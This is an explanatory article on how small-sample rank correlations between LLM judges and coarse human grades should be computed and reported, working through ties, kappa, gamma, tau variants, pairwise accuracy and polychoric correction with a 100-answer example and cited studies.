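# What small-sample rank correlations with coarse human labels can and cannot show

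## How a judge is checked against human labels

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that scores the outputs of other models in place of a person. It receives an output (such as a summary, a piece of medical advice or a legal argument), scoring instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score. Before relying on those scores, researchers usually have people grade a small share of the same outputs and summarize in one number how well the two sets of grades agree. That number is most often a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the judge and the people order the outputs. Researchers then use it to justify trusting the judge's later scores, which no person checks.

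Judges have spread because they are cheaper and faster than human review. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes expert review of clinical text as slow, expensive and unable to keep up with the volume that models produce. The same pressure exists outside healthcare. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37%) compared it with people.

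People use judge scores to choose between models and to train them. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), for example, ranks eight language models on their ability to write research reports, with GPT-5.1 doing most of the scoring. In reinforcement learning, a judge can supply a numerical reward for each of a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. Of the 49 health-care studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 37 used the judge only to evaluate, three used it as a source of reward, and nine built it into a larger system of cooperating models. A judge's mistakes can lead someone to pick the wrong model, and when the judge supplies rewards, the model being trained learns from those mistakes.

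### The validation sample

The validation sample consists of the outputs that both the judge and people score. It is small because scoring each item takes human time, which is also why the judge exists. Xie and colleagues had four experts review 50 reports. Among the health-care studies that involved human evaluators, the median number of evaluators was three.

Human labels are also coarse. Two careful readers who mark an essay out of 100 will rarely give it the same score, so scoring instructions normally offer between two and five grades, with a description of each. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to score each answer 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partial answer or 1 for a full one. Even with this simple scale, they ran a 350-task pilot and required 80% accuracy before the main labeling could start. Three annotators then labeled each of 1,994 answers,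 a far larger sample than most validation studies use.

### One hundred answers

Suppose people grade 100 answers as poor, adequate or good, and a judge grades the same answers low, middle or high. The counts come out like this:

| Human label | Judge: low | Judge: middle | Judge: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Adequate | 10 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
| Good | 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
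| Total | 24 | 44 | 32 | 100 |

The judge's grades partly track the human labels. Of the 30 answers that people call good, the judge gives 18 its top grade and only two its bottom one. But the grades and labels often differ. Exact agreement, the share of answers on the diagonal of the table, is 12 + 28 + 18 out of 100, or 58%.

To turn the table into a correlation, start with the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For each item, take the distance of the human score x from the average human score, and the distance of the judge's score y from the judge's average. Multiply the two distances, add up the products over all items, and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

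r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

Pearson's formula needs numbers, and a grade is only a position in an order. Nobody knows whether the step from poor to adequate is as large as the step from adequate to good. Spearman's rho gets around this by using ranks. An item's rank is its place when all the items stand in order from worst to best, and rho is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. Items with the same grade share the average of the places they occupy between them. The 20 poor answers occupy places 1 to 20, for instance, so each gets rank 10.5. The average of all 100 ranks is 50.5, which gives the following distances:

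| Grade | Answers | Places | Shared rank | Distance from 50.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: poor | 20 | 1–20 | 10.5 | −40 |
| Human: adequate | 50 | 21–70 | 45.5 | −5 |
| Human: good | 30 | 71–100 | 85.5 | +35 |
| Judge: low | 24 | 1–24 | 12.5 | −38 |
| Judge: middle | 44 | 25–68 | 46.5 | −4 |
| Judge: high | 32 | 69–100 | 84.5 | +34 |

Each of the nine cells in the first table now contributes its count times the two distances. The 12 answers that both sides put at the bottom add 12 × (−40) × (−38) = 18,240. The two answers that people call good and the judge calls low subtract 2 × 35 × 38 = 2,660. All nine cells together come to 34,260. The squared distances add up to 70,000 for the human ranks and 72,352 for the judge's, so

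rho = 34,260 / √(70,000 × 72,352) ≈ 0.48

Many textbooks give a shortcut based on squared differences between ranks. It is exact only when no two items share a rank, and on this table it would return 0.56.

The table can also be read as pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people rank its two answers in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. One hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, of which 1,780 are concordant and 372 are discordant. The other 2,798 are ties, in which the judge, the people or both gave the two answers the same grade. Other rank coefficients, such as Kendall's tau-b and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, use these counts directly and differ in how they treat ties.

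*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies that report a correlation between a judge and medical experts. The values run from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The imaginary judge's 0.48 would be among the lower values, though the comparison is loose because most of those are Pearson correlations.

### From the sample to everything else

The 100 answers are a sample of all the answers of this kind that the judge might ever score. The correlation between the judge's scores and human labels over that whole collection is the population value. Nobody can compute it, because most of those answers will never get a human label. The 0.48 is an estimate of it, and another 100 answers would have given a somewhat different estimate.

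An estimate is often reported with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the population value were exactly zero. One can estimate it by shuffling the judge's 100 grades at random among the answers many thousands of times, recomputing rho each time, and taking the share of shuffles in which rho is at least as far from zero as the observed value. For a rho of 0.48 on 100 answers, the p-value is far below 0.001.

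A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a procedure that captures the population value in 95% of repeated samples. In the example, it runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which is wide. The p-value comes from the same 100 answers, and it can look impressive even when the interval is wide enough to suggest that more data is needed.

### The same order or the same grade

Write the three grades as 1, 2 and 3 on both sides, and then add one to every score the judge gives, so that its low, middle and high become 2, 3 and 4. Every answer keeps its place in the judge's order, so every rank stays the same and rho is still 0.48. Exact agreement, however, collapses from 58% to 20%, because the only matches left are the ten adequate answers that the judge had called low and the ten good ones it had called middle. (The trick needs a scale with room at the top. If the judge had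 to stop at 3, its middle and high answers would pile up there, and the new ties would change rho.)

Rho measures association, meaning whether two raters put items in the same order. Whether they give the same item the same grade is a question of agreement. The usual statistic for agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

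Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they assigned grades at random while keeping their overall grade frequencies. In the example, it is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.50 × 0.44 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 36%. Kappa is therefore (0.58 − 0.364) / (1 − 0.364), or 0.34. After the one-grade shift, kappa drops to −0.07, which means agreement is slightly below chance.

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can lower a judge's score substantially. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33 percentage points for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48.

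In practice, a judge can correlate strongly with human scores without agreeing closely with them. Of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. Measured by kappa, only 27 of those 36 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better. The other nine captured the general pattern of good and bad answers but gave noticeably different grades.

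A judge that is equally harsh on every model lowers all their scores by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Harshness towards only some models is a form of judge bias and can change the ranking. If the score decides whether an answer passes, even constant harshness is a serious fault, because the judge can correlate highly with human graders and still fail many answers they would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the judge's average distance from the human grade and kappa at the pass mark alongside the correlations.

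### What papers report

According to Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), researchers commonly check the judge on a small human-labelled sample, report a statistic such as kappa, and then analyse the judge's scores as though people had given them.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), a typical case, tests whether clearing up ambiguities in a business problem improves a language model's advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the advice, scoring it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To validate the judge, the researchers had 16 practising managers rate ten decision scenarios on the same criteria, giving 40 average human scores to compare with the judge's. Spearman's rho was 0.715, Kendall's tau 0.606 and Pearson's r 0.729. The paper reports p < 0.001 for all three but no confidence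 intervals.

The same results also show that a judge's scores can be associated with human scores without matching them. The judge's average score was 3.53, about one point below the managers' 4.58. In 17 of the 40 cases the two differed by more than one point, a large gap on a five-point scale, although the paper calls the result "acceptable practical agreement". The judge was also harsher on some criteria than on others. It scored 1.46 points below the managers on whether the advice respected the constraints of the problem, but only 0.51 below on whether the advice was practical to carry out. After this check, Ozturk Birim and colleagues adopted the judge's scores as their primary measure of quality. That is defensible for comparing answers on one criterion, where the order matters more than the level. The scores would be a poor basis for deciding whether a piece of advice is good enough,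 or which of the four criteria the model handles worst.

Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, got nearly the same number but drew a weaker conclusion from it. They used GPT-5 as a judge to compare seven versions of a system that answers questions about Swiss companies. They checked 40 of the judge's scores against human labels and found a rho of 0.752 and a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.702. They treat the judge's scores as comparative indicators and say that human validation is still necessary.

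Other papers make stronger claims from weaker results. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, validates its judge on 50 cases reviewed by four legal experts. Rho ranged from 0.453 to 0.770 across four criteria, each with p < 0.001, and the paper concludes that the judge "aligns closely with expert legal reasoning". The lowest rho is below the 0.48 of the worked example. The paper also calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial", although the scale most researchers use for such labels classifies values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate".

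Fuller reporting takes little space. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which had 15 people rate the quality of analogies, averages their 1,318 ratings into 90 items so that repeated ratings of the same text aren't counted as extra data. It reports a rho of 0.663, with a 95% interval from 0.534 to 0.763, and also gives rho separately for each model that wrote the analogies. The same judge reached 0.807 on one model's 30 items and 0.502 on another's 30.

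## How ties change the coefficient

Of the 2,798 ties in the worked example, some come from the judge alone, some from the people alone and some from both:

| | Judge ranks the pair | Judge ties the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rank the pair | 1,780 concordant, 372 discordant | 948 | 3,100 |
| People tie the pair | 1,080 | 770 | 1,850 |
| Total | 3,232 | 1,718 | 4,950 |

The judge and the people both rate the two answers as equal in 770 pairs. Kendall's tau and its relatives don't count these ties as successes, even though the two sides agree.

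### Four coefficients from one table

Write C for the number of concordant pairs and D for the number of discordant ones. Both versions of Kendall's tau, and gamma, start from C − D, which is 1,408 here, and divide it by different things. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs:

tau-a = (C − D) / all pairs = 1,408 / 4,950 ≈ 0.28

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out every pair that either side ties:

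gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 1,408 / 2,152 ≈ 0.65

Tau-b is a compromise. It takes the number of pairs that people rank and the number that the judge ranks, and divides by the square root of their product:

tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs people rank × pairs the judge ranks) = 1,408 / √(3,100 × 3,232) ≈ 0.44

Somers' d corrects for ties on one side only. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) compares it with gamma and tau-b. With the human labels as the reference, d is 1,408 / 3,100, or 0.45. Of the pairs that people rank, the judge gets 57% right, gets 12% backwards, and ties the other 31%. Somers' d is the difference between the first two percentages.

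The rho of 0.48 already contains a correction for ties. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, call this corrected version the grade correlation, where "grade" is an old statistical term for an item's relative position and has nothing to do with marks. They keep the name Spearman's rho for an uncorrected version, which divides by the spread the ranks would have had without ties. For n items it is

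uncorrected rho = (12 / n³) × Σ(human rank distance × judge rank distance) = 12 × 34,260 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.41

Most statistical software calculates the corrected version and labels it Spearman's rho, so a published rho is usually the grade correlation.

| Coefficient | Treatment of ties | Value |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | All pairs stay in the denominator | 0.28 |
| tau-b | Partial correction, using each side's ties | 0.44 |
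| rho (grade correlation) | Tied items share a rank, and the denominator uses the actual spread of ranks | 0.48 |
| gamma | Tied pairs drop out | 0.65 |

Using the same 100 answers, one researcher could report tau-a and fairly call this judge's association with the human labels weak, while another could report gamma and call it strong, without either making an arithmetic error. *smartcor* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing a correlation method automatically, treats tau-b as the more conservative choice when ties are common. But if a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", readers can't tell whether to compare the number with the 0.28 or the 0.44.

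### How high a perfect judge can score

When people give some answers the same grade, a judge can give every answer a different score without ever putting two answers in the opposite order to the people. Its ordering can't be improved, but tau-a, tau-b and rho all stay below 1. A coefficient's attainable maximum is the highest value it can reach given how often each grade is used.

Pohle and colleagues write the tie corrections in terms of two probabilities, and these also give the maximum. The single-tie probability, ζ, is the chance that two randomly drawn items have the same grade. The double-tie probability, ζ₂, is the chance that three do. If p is the share of items with a given grade, then

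ζ = Σp² and ζ₂ = Σp³

with the sum running over the grades. The human labels in the example have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so ζ is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38 and ζ₂ is 0.008 + 0.125 + 0.027 = 0.16.

The perfect judge has no discordant pairs. Its concordant pairs are all the pairs that people rank, which in a large sample make up a share 1 − ζ of the total. That is the maximum of tau-a. For tau-b, the people rank a share 1 − ζ of the pairs and the judge ranks all of them, so the maximum is

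tau-b: (1 − ζ) / √((1 − ζ) × 1) = √(1 − ζ)

Gamma reaches 1, because the pairs that people tie have dropped out.

For rho, place the items on a line from 0 to 1 according to rank. The judge's untied ranks spread evenly along the line and have a variance of 1/12. The human ranks bunch up, because all items with the same label sit at the middle of the stretch they share, and this reduces their variance to (1 − ζ₂)/12. When the judge's order is perfect, each of those middles is exactly the average of the judge's positions for the same items. It follows that the covariance of the two sets of ranks equals the smaller variance, (1 − ζ₂)/12. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so

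rho: [(1 − ζ₂)/12] / √((1 − ζ₂)/12 × 1/12) = √(1 − ζ₂)

These formulas give the following maxima for a perfect judge without ties:

| How people use the grades | tau-a | tau-b | rho | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades, 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Two grades, 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Three equal grades | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Three grades, 20/50/30 (the example) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
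| Five equal grades | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Five grades, 2/3/5/30/60 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1 |

The number of grades on the form matters less than how people use them. A five-point scale on which 90% of the labels are 4s and 5s has about the same maxima as a pass/fail label that splits evenly. The worst case in the table is also a common one. If people are checking for a rare fault, such as dangerous advice, and find it in 10% of the answers, a judge that ranks every faulty answer below every sound one gets a rho of 0.52. The same 0.52 on five equally common grades would be far from perfect. Comparing published values of rho across datasets is therefore risky unless the labels are spread in a similar way. (The maxima come from the arithmetic of ties alone. How much the grades reveal about finer differences in quality is a separate question.)

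Tau-b and rho also change when the judge's grades are coarse. With the same 90/10 labels and a judge that gives only a pass or a fail, both coefficients are 1 if the judge fails exactly the ten answers out of 100 that people fail. If it also fails 40 sound answers, there are 500 concordant pairs, 900 pairs that people rank and 2,500 that the judge ranks, so tau-b is 500 / √(900 × 2,500), or 0.33. Rho is also 0.33. Gamma is 1 in both cases.

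In the worked example, the judge and the human raters use their grades in similar proportions, so the mismatch lowers the coefficients only slightly. If the judge kept its 24 low, 44 middle and 32 high grades but assigned them as well as possible, tau-b would be 0.94 and rho 0.95. The actual values are 0.44 and 0.48, mainly because the judge puts many answers in the wrong order or fails to separate them.

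### The case for and against gamma

Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma to tau-b because gamma always reaches 1 under perfect dependence. Tau-b and the grade correlation reduce the shortfall from 1 without removing it, and they know of no equally simple fix for rho. Wermuth (2026) gives the reasoning behind the preference for gamma in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*. The maximum of a dependence measure shouldn't be determined by how often each category occurs, because that is separate from how strongly the two variables depend on each other.

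Wermuth's example shows the same problem, though its categories have no order and so need other coefficients. In a table of Christians, Jews and Muslims living in Germany, Poland and Czechia, 99% of the Muslims and 95% of the Jews live in Germany. The dependence could hardly be stronger given the total number of people in each religion and each country, yet Cramér's V, a popular measure that runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.13.

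Gamma ignores ties, so a judge that rarely separates two answers can still get a high value. Suppose a judge gives 98 of the same 100 answers its middle grade, one answer that people call poor its low grade, and one answer that people call good its high grade. This produces 149 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so gamma is 1, its maximum. But those 149 pairs are 3% of all pairs, and the judge does not rank the other 98 answers against each other. Tau-b for this judge is 0.19, rho is 0.20 and tau-a is 0.03.

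The pass/fail judge that failed 50 answers has the same problem in a milder form. Its grades never contradict the human labels, which is what gamma measures, but they don't separate the ten faulty answers from the 40 sound ones it also failed. Its tau-b of 0.33 therefore reflects a real defect, whereas the perfect judge without ties has a tau-b of only 0.42 despite separating every faulty answer from every sound one. Wermuth's principle is convincing when the human labels cause the ceiling, because the judge can't change how often people use each grade, but less so when the judge's own grades cause it.

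*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a neuroscience paper, supports using tau-a when some of the models under comparison predict ties, because on average it gives a tied prediction no advantage over a random ordering of the same items. Tau-b can favor the ties, as the 90/10 labels show. The perfect judge without ties has to put the 90 sound answers in some order, and the human labels can't show whether that order means anything. Replacing that order with ties raises tau-b from 0.42 to 1 and leaves tau-a at 0.18, although the judge separates sound answers from faulty ones no better than before. The same paper proposes a version of rho that averages over all random ways of breaking the ties. On the 100 answers it comes to 0.41, like the uncorrected rho.

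The best coefficient therefore depends on the use. Tau-a is fair for comparing several judges on the same labelled items, because the human labels set the same upper limit for all of them, but its value means little by itself. Gamma is informative when reported with the share of pairs it uses, which is 43% in the worked example. For a single judge used to rank outputs, Somers' d with the human labels as reference seems the most direct, since it covers every pair that people could tell apart and ties by the judge lower it.

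### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems early, because their field has compared automatic judges (which it calls metrics) in a yearly competition for more than a decade. The organisers changed their treatment of ties several times, using gamma in 2013, tau-b in 2021 and 2022, and in many other years a version of tau that counted every tie by the metric as a mistake. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reanalysed the 2022 data and found that a metric that asks GPT-4 for a score ranked first of 18 on English–German translations under tau-b, but 15th when ties counted as mistakes.

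In these data, expert translators had marked the errors in each translation, and 53% of the English–German pairs had tied human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. The GPT-4 metric gave equal scores to 70% of the pairs, while COMET-22, a model trained to predict a decimal quality score, did so for only 1.3%.

The paper gives a small example of what the usual coefficients miss. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that people tie. Tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. Gamma is 0.78 for the first and 1 for the second.

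Deutsch and colleagues also showed how someone could raise a metric's score by adding ties. The competition often computed tau-b separately for each source sentence, across the 13 to 15 systems that had translated it, and then averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined because of a division by zero, and in practice those sentences were left out of the average. A metric that gives tied scores whenever a sentence is hard to judge is therefore evaluated only on the easier sentences. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by rounding the scores of Metric-X, one of the best metrics, into a few equal-width buckets. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin as the number of sentences included in the average fell.

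In the official results, MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, had an accidental advantage over Metric-X. Its average tau-b was 0.281 against 0.270 for Metric-X, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences they had in common, Metric-X was ahead, with 0.296.

Their remedy is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the metric either ranks correctly or correctly ties:

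pairwise accuracy = (C + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge and people order the same way or both tie. For the 100 answers it is (1,780 + 770) / 4,950, or about 0.52. It is defined even when every score is the same, so no group of items has to be dropped. It runs from 0 to 1, but 0.5 has no special meaning. A judge that gives all 100 answers the same grade gets 0.37, because people tie 37% of the pairs. Shuffling the example judge's grades at random gives 0.33 on average. The judge's 0.52 is higher than both, but "right about half the time" may sound more impressive than it is to a reader who expects few ties.

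Pairwise accuracy has the opposite bias to gamma. The perfect judge without ties gets only 0.63 on the 100 answers because it never predicts a tie, so it is wrong on all 1,850 pairs that people tie. Deutsch and colleagues deal with this through tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, ε. The procedure tries the score difference of every pair as ε, or of a random subset when there are too many pairs, and keeps the one with the highest pairwise accuracy.

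Calibration doesn't remove the ceiling. Suppose the perfect judge scores the 100 answers from 1 to 100. The best single threshold treats scores less than 20 apart as ties, which raises the judge's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.82. No single threshold can get every pair right, because answers 20 and 21 have different human labels while answers 21 and 70 have the same one. The ceiling depends on how the judge spaces its scores. Calibration changes nothing for the coarse judge in the worked example, because treating neighbouring grades as ties would lower its accuracy to 0.45.

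The threshold can also produce ties that don't form consistent groups. If it is 1.5, a score of 2 is tied with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not tied with each other. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a fixed threshold assumes a given difference in score means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

A bigger concern is that they choose the threshold on the same data they use to rank the metrics. When they took it from the previous year's competition, the result for one metric, BLEURT-20, hardly changed on English–German. On Chinese–English, the threshold transferred poorly from either year to the other. They suspect this was because people had tied 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the other. They defend fitting on the test data as a way to treat all metrics equally, which is reasonable for a comparison. But if a judge's threshold is fitted on its own validation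 sample, the resulting accuracy will tend to be somewhat higher than its accuracy on new outputs, especially if the sample is small.

The gap between the best metric and a trivial one can also be small. In the English–German results, the best metric reached 0.605 after calibration, while a dummy metric that tied every pair got 0.534.

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) applied the method to language-model judges a year later, in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* They had three people rate answers from 1 to 3 on 20 tasks. On average, 56% of the pairs in a task had equal human ratings, and on one task every answer got a 1, which leaves tau and rho undefined. They changed the procedure to fit a single threshold per evaluation method across all the tasks, because on a task where every pair is tied, a threshold as wide as the whole scale would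 make any evaluation method look perfect.

In English, GPT-4 reached an average pairwise accuracy of 0.81 with a reference answer in its instructions and 0.62 without one. ROUGE-L, which only measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, scored 0.75. People tied 56% of the pairs, so a judge that gave every answer the same grade would have scored about 0.56. GPT-4's score without reference answers was not much higher, which isn't apparent from the 0.62 alone.

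### Ties in small samples

The share of tied pairs depends on how often people use each grade, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. But in a small sample, ties can leave almost no variation in the labels. If 90% of all labels are the same, a random sample of ten items will contain only that label about 35% of the time, and rho is then undefined.

In *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025), experts scored answers from POLLUX, a benchmark of Russian-language writing, as 0, 1 or 2 on most criteria. Such a scale produces many tied ranks in small subsamples, so the paper pooled the ratings by model and by type of task before computing rho. With GPT-4o as the judge, rho then ranged from 0.616 to 0.771 depending on which model had written the answers.

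Pooling makes the coefficient more stable, but it also changes what the coefficient measures. In POLLUX, the pooled ratings come from criteria with very different typical scores. GPT-4o's answers averaged 1.99 for avoiding excessive repetition and 0.04 for showing initiative. A judge that had learned only which criteria usually get high scores would therefore have a positive rho, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one on any single criterion.

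Averaging several people's labels hides ties. Two answers with averages of 1.67 and 2.00 get different ranks, although one rater changing a label could reverse their order. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020) examined 18 datasets of speech-quality ratings. In 86% of cases, the gap between neighbouring averages was smaller than the 95% confidence interval of one of the two averages. Treating such near-ties as real differences changes rho most when there are fewer than about 15 items.

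### What a report has to state

When the human and the judge both use only a few grades, the most useful thing a paper can print is a table of human labels against judge grades. In the worked example, the table has nine counts, from which a reader can calculate every coefficient above and its maximum. If the judge gives finely graded scores, a reader can use the share of items with each human label to calculate the maxima for a perfect judge without ties. The share of pairs that the judge ties shows how closely it fits that case.

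The paper should also name the exact version of the coefficient, since "Kendall's tau" covers at least two, and "Spearman's rho" may or may not include the correction for ties. If it uses gamma, it should report the share of pairs that gamma counts. If it averages over tasks or source sentences, it should report how many groups dropped out because all their scores were equal. If it uses pairwise accuracy, it should report the threshold, the data used to fit it, and the accuracy of a judge that calls every pair a tie.

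Some papers check for ties before relying on a coefficient. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses rho to relate a model's confidence to the number of distinct answers it gives. The paper warns that rho can mislead when one value dominates, and it first shows that no single number of answers dominates its data. The equivalent check for a judge compared with coarse human labels is to count how often people used each grade. A correct p-value also requires these counts, because ties change the variance of most of these coefficients.

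## What is lost when quality is recorded in a few grades

People often give two answers the same grade even though one is better, because the form has too few grades to separate them. If quality varies continuously, each grade covers a range of quality, and a label shows only which range an answer falls in. This makes the judge's correlation with the labels lower than its correlation with quality itself. It also discards information that no later calculation can recover.

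### How coarse labels shrink a correlation

Suppose the quality Z of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge gives finely graded scores, scaled the same way, and their correlation with Z is r. If the scores and Z are jointly normal, answers of quality Z get an average score of rZ. The label depends only on Z, so the covariance between score and label is r times the covariance between quality and label. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

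corr(score, label) = r × corr(quality, label)

The last term is the shrinkage factor. It depends on where people cut the scale and on nothing about the judge. Number the grades 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that an answer's label is 1 plus the number of cuts below its quality. A cut at c adds φ(c), the height of the normal curve at that point, to the covariance, so

shrinkage factor = Σφ(c) / standard deviation of the labels

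With three equally common grades, the cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43, and the curve's height is 0.364 at each, or 0.727 in total before rounding. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.816, so the factor is 0.727 / 0.816, or 0.89. With a 90/10 split, there is one cut, 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, where the curve's height is 0.175. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.300, so the factor is 0.175 / 0.300, or 0.58.

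| How people use the grades | Shrinkage factor | A correlation of 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades, 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Two grades, 90/10 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Three equal grades | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Three grades, 20/50/30 (the example) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Five equal grades | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Five grades, 2/3/5/30/60 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

All six values in the last column could come from the same judge. (For a perfect judge r is 1, so the factor is also the attainable maximum of Pearson's correlation when the judge's scores are normally distributed.)

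*Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, 2009) gives a factor of 0.859 for three grades, lower than the 0.89 above. It assumes grades of equal width between −3 and 3 standard deviations, which puts 68% of the answers in the middle grade. The paper also applies its factors to 19 correlations from management and psychology journals, and finds that coarse scales had lowered these correlations by 13% on average.

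If the judge also uses only a few grades, the correlation shrinks again. Aguinis and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the factors for both scales, but the rule is approximate and they warn against using it on two-grade scales. In the *smartcor* simulations, for example, splitting two variables with a correlation of 0.80 into equal halves reduced the correlation to 0.59. Dividing that twice by the published two-grade factor, 0.816, gives 0.89, well above the true 0.80.

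### Polychoric and polyserial correlation

Polychoric correlation is a more exact way to undo the shrinkage. It assumes that each grade, on both sides, covers a range of a hidden continuous variable, and it estimates the correlation, R, between the two hidden variables. The standard model, described in *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (Welz, Mair and Alfons, 2024), assumes that these variables are jointly normal. Each pair of grades then corresponds to a rectangle under a bell-shaped surface, and the volume between the rectangle and the surface is the probability of that pair.

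The usual shortcut begins by taking the cuts from how often each grade occurs. In the worked example, people call 20% of the answers poor and 70% either poor or adequate, so their cuts are at −0.84 and 0.52. The judge's cuts are at −0.71 and 0.47. A computer then searches for the value of R that makes the observed table most probable, by maximizing

Σ count in cell × log(probability of cell, given R)

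For the 100 answers, the result is 0.59, compared with a rho of 0.48. In *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data*, Quan, Booth and Wells (2018) derive a formula that links R to tau-a instead, and it gives 0.60.

Polyserial correlation is the version for a judge with finely graded scores, where only the human labels are divided into a few grades. Dividing the observed Pearson correlation by the shrinkage factor gives a quick estimate, which turns 0.41 on 90/10 labels back into 0.70.

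The 0.59 overstates the performance of the judge in the example, because it describes a hidden score, while users see only the judge's three grades. Under the same model, the correlation between those grades and the hidden quality is 0.53, which is 0.59 times 0.90, the shrinkage factor for the judge's own grades. Correcting for coarse human labels makes sense because they are only a way of measuring quality, but correcting for the judge's coarseness counts distinctions that are missing from its grades.

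### How far to trust the corrected number

The corrected value is less stable than the one it replaces. *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables* notes that polychoric correlations have larger standard errors than Pearson correlations, even when the model is right. In *smartcor*'s simulations with 500 items and a true correlation of 0.80, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.025 with three grades and 0.018 with nine. With 100 items, those figures would more than double.

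Empty cells cause a worse problem. Suppose people find ten faulty answers among 100, and the judge flags those ten plus five others, so the cell for faulty answers the judge missed is empty. Pearson's correlation is 0.79, but the polychoric estimate is 1, because the five false alarms are consistent with a stricter cut on the same hidden scale. If the judge had missed one faulty answer and still flagged 15, the estimate would be 0.94. Some software adds half an answer to an empty cell, so the result depends on that convention.

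The normality assumption in Quan and colleagues requires only that some order-preserving rescaling would make the hidden variables jointly normal, so quality itself needn't follow a bell curve. But no rescaling can satisfy the assumption if a judge easily separates bad answers from adequate ones and can't tell good from excellent, because the association then weakens as quality rises.

*smartcor* includes a test that compares the observed counts with those the fitted model predicts. The test can't be used on a two-by-two table, because the model can always fit one exactly. A three-by-three table leaves three degrees of freedom, and for the 100 answers the p-value is about 0.7. This is only weak support for the model, because it predicts fewer than two answers in each of the two corner cells where the judge and the people disagree most. With more data, the assumption often fails such tests.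 Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, tested it on 2,236 people's answers to a personality questionnaire and rejected it at the 5% level for 287 of 300 pairs of questions.

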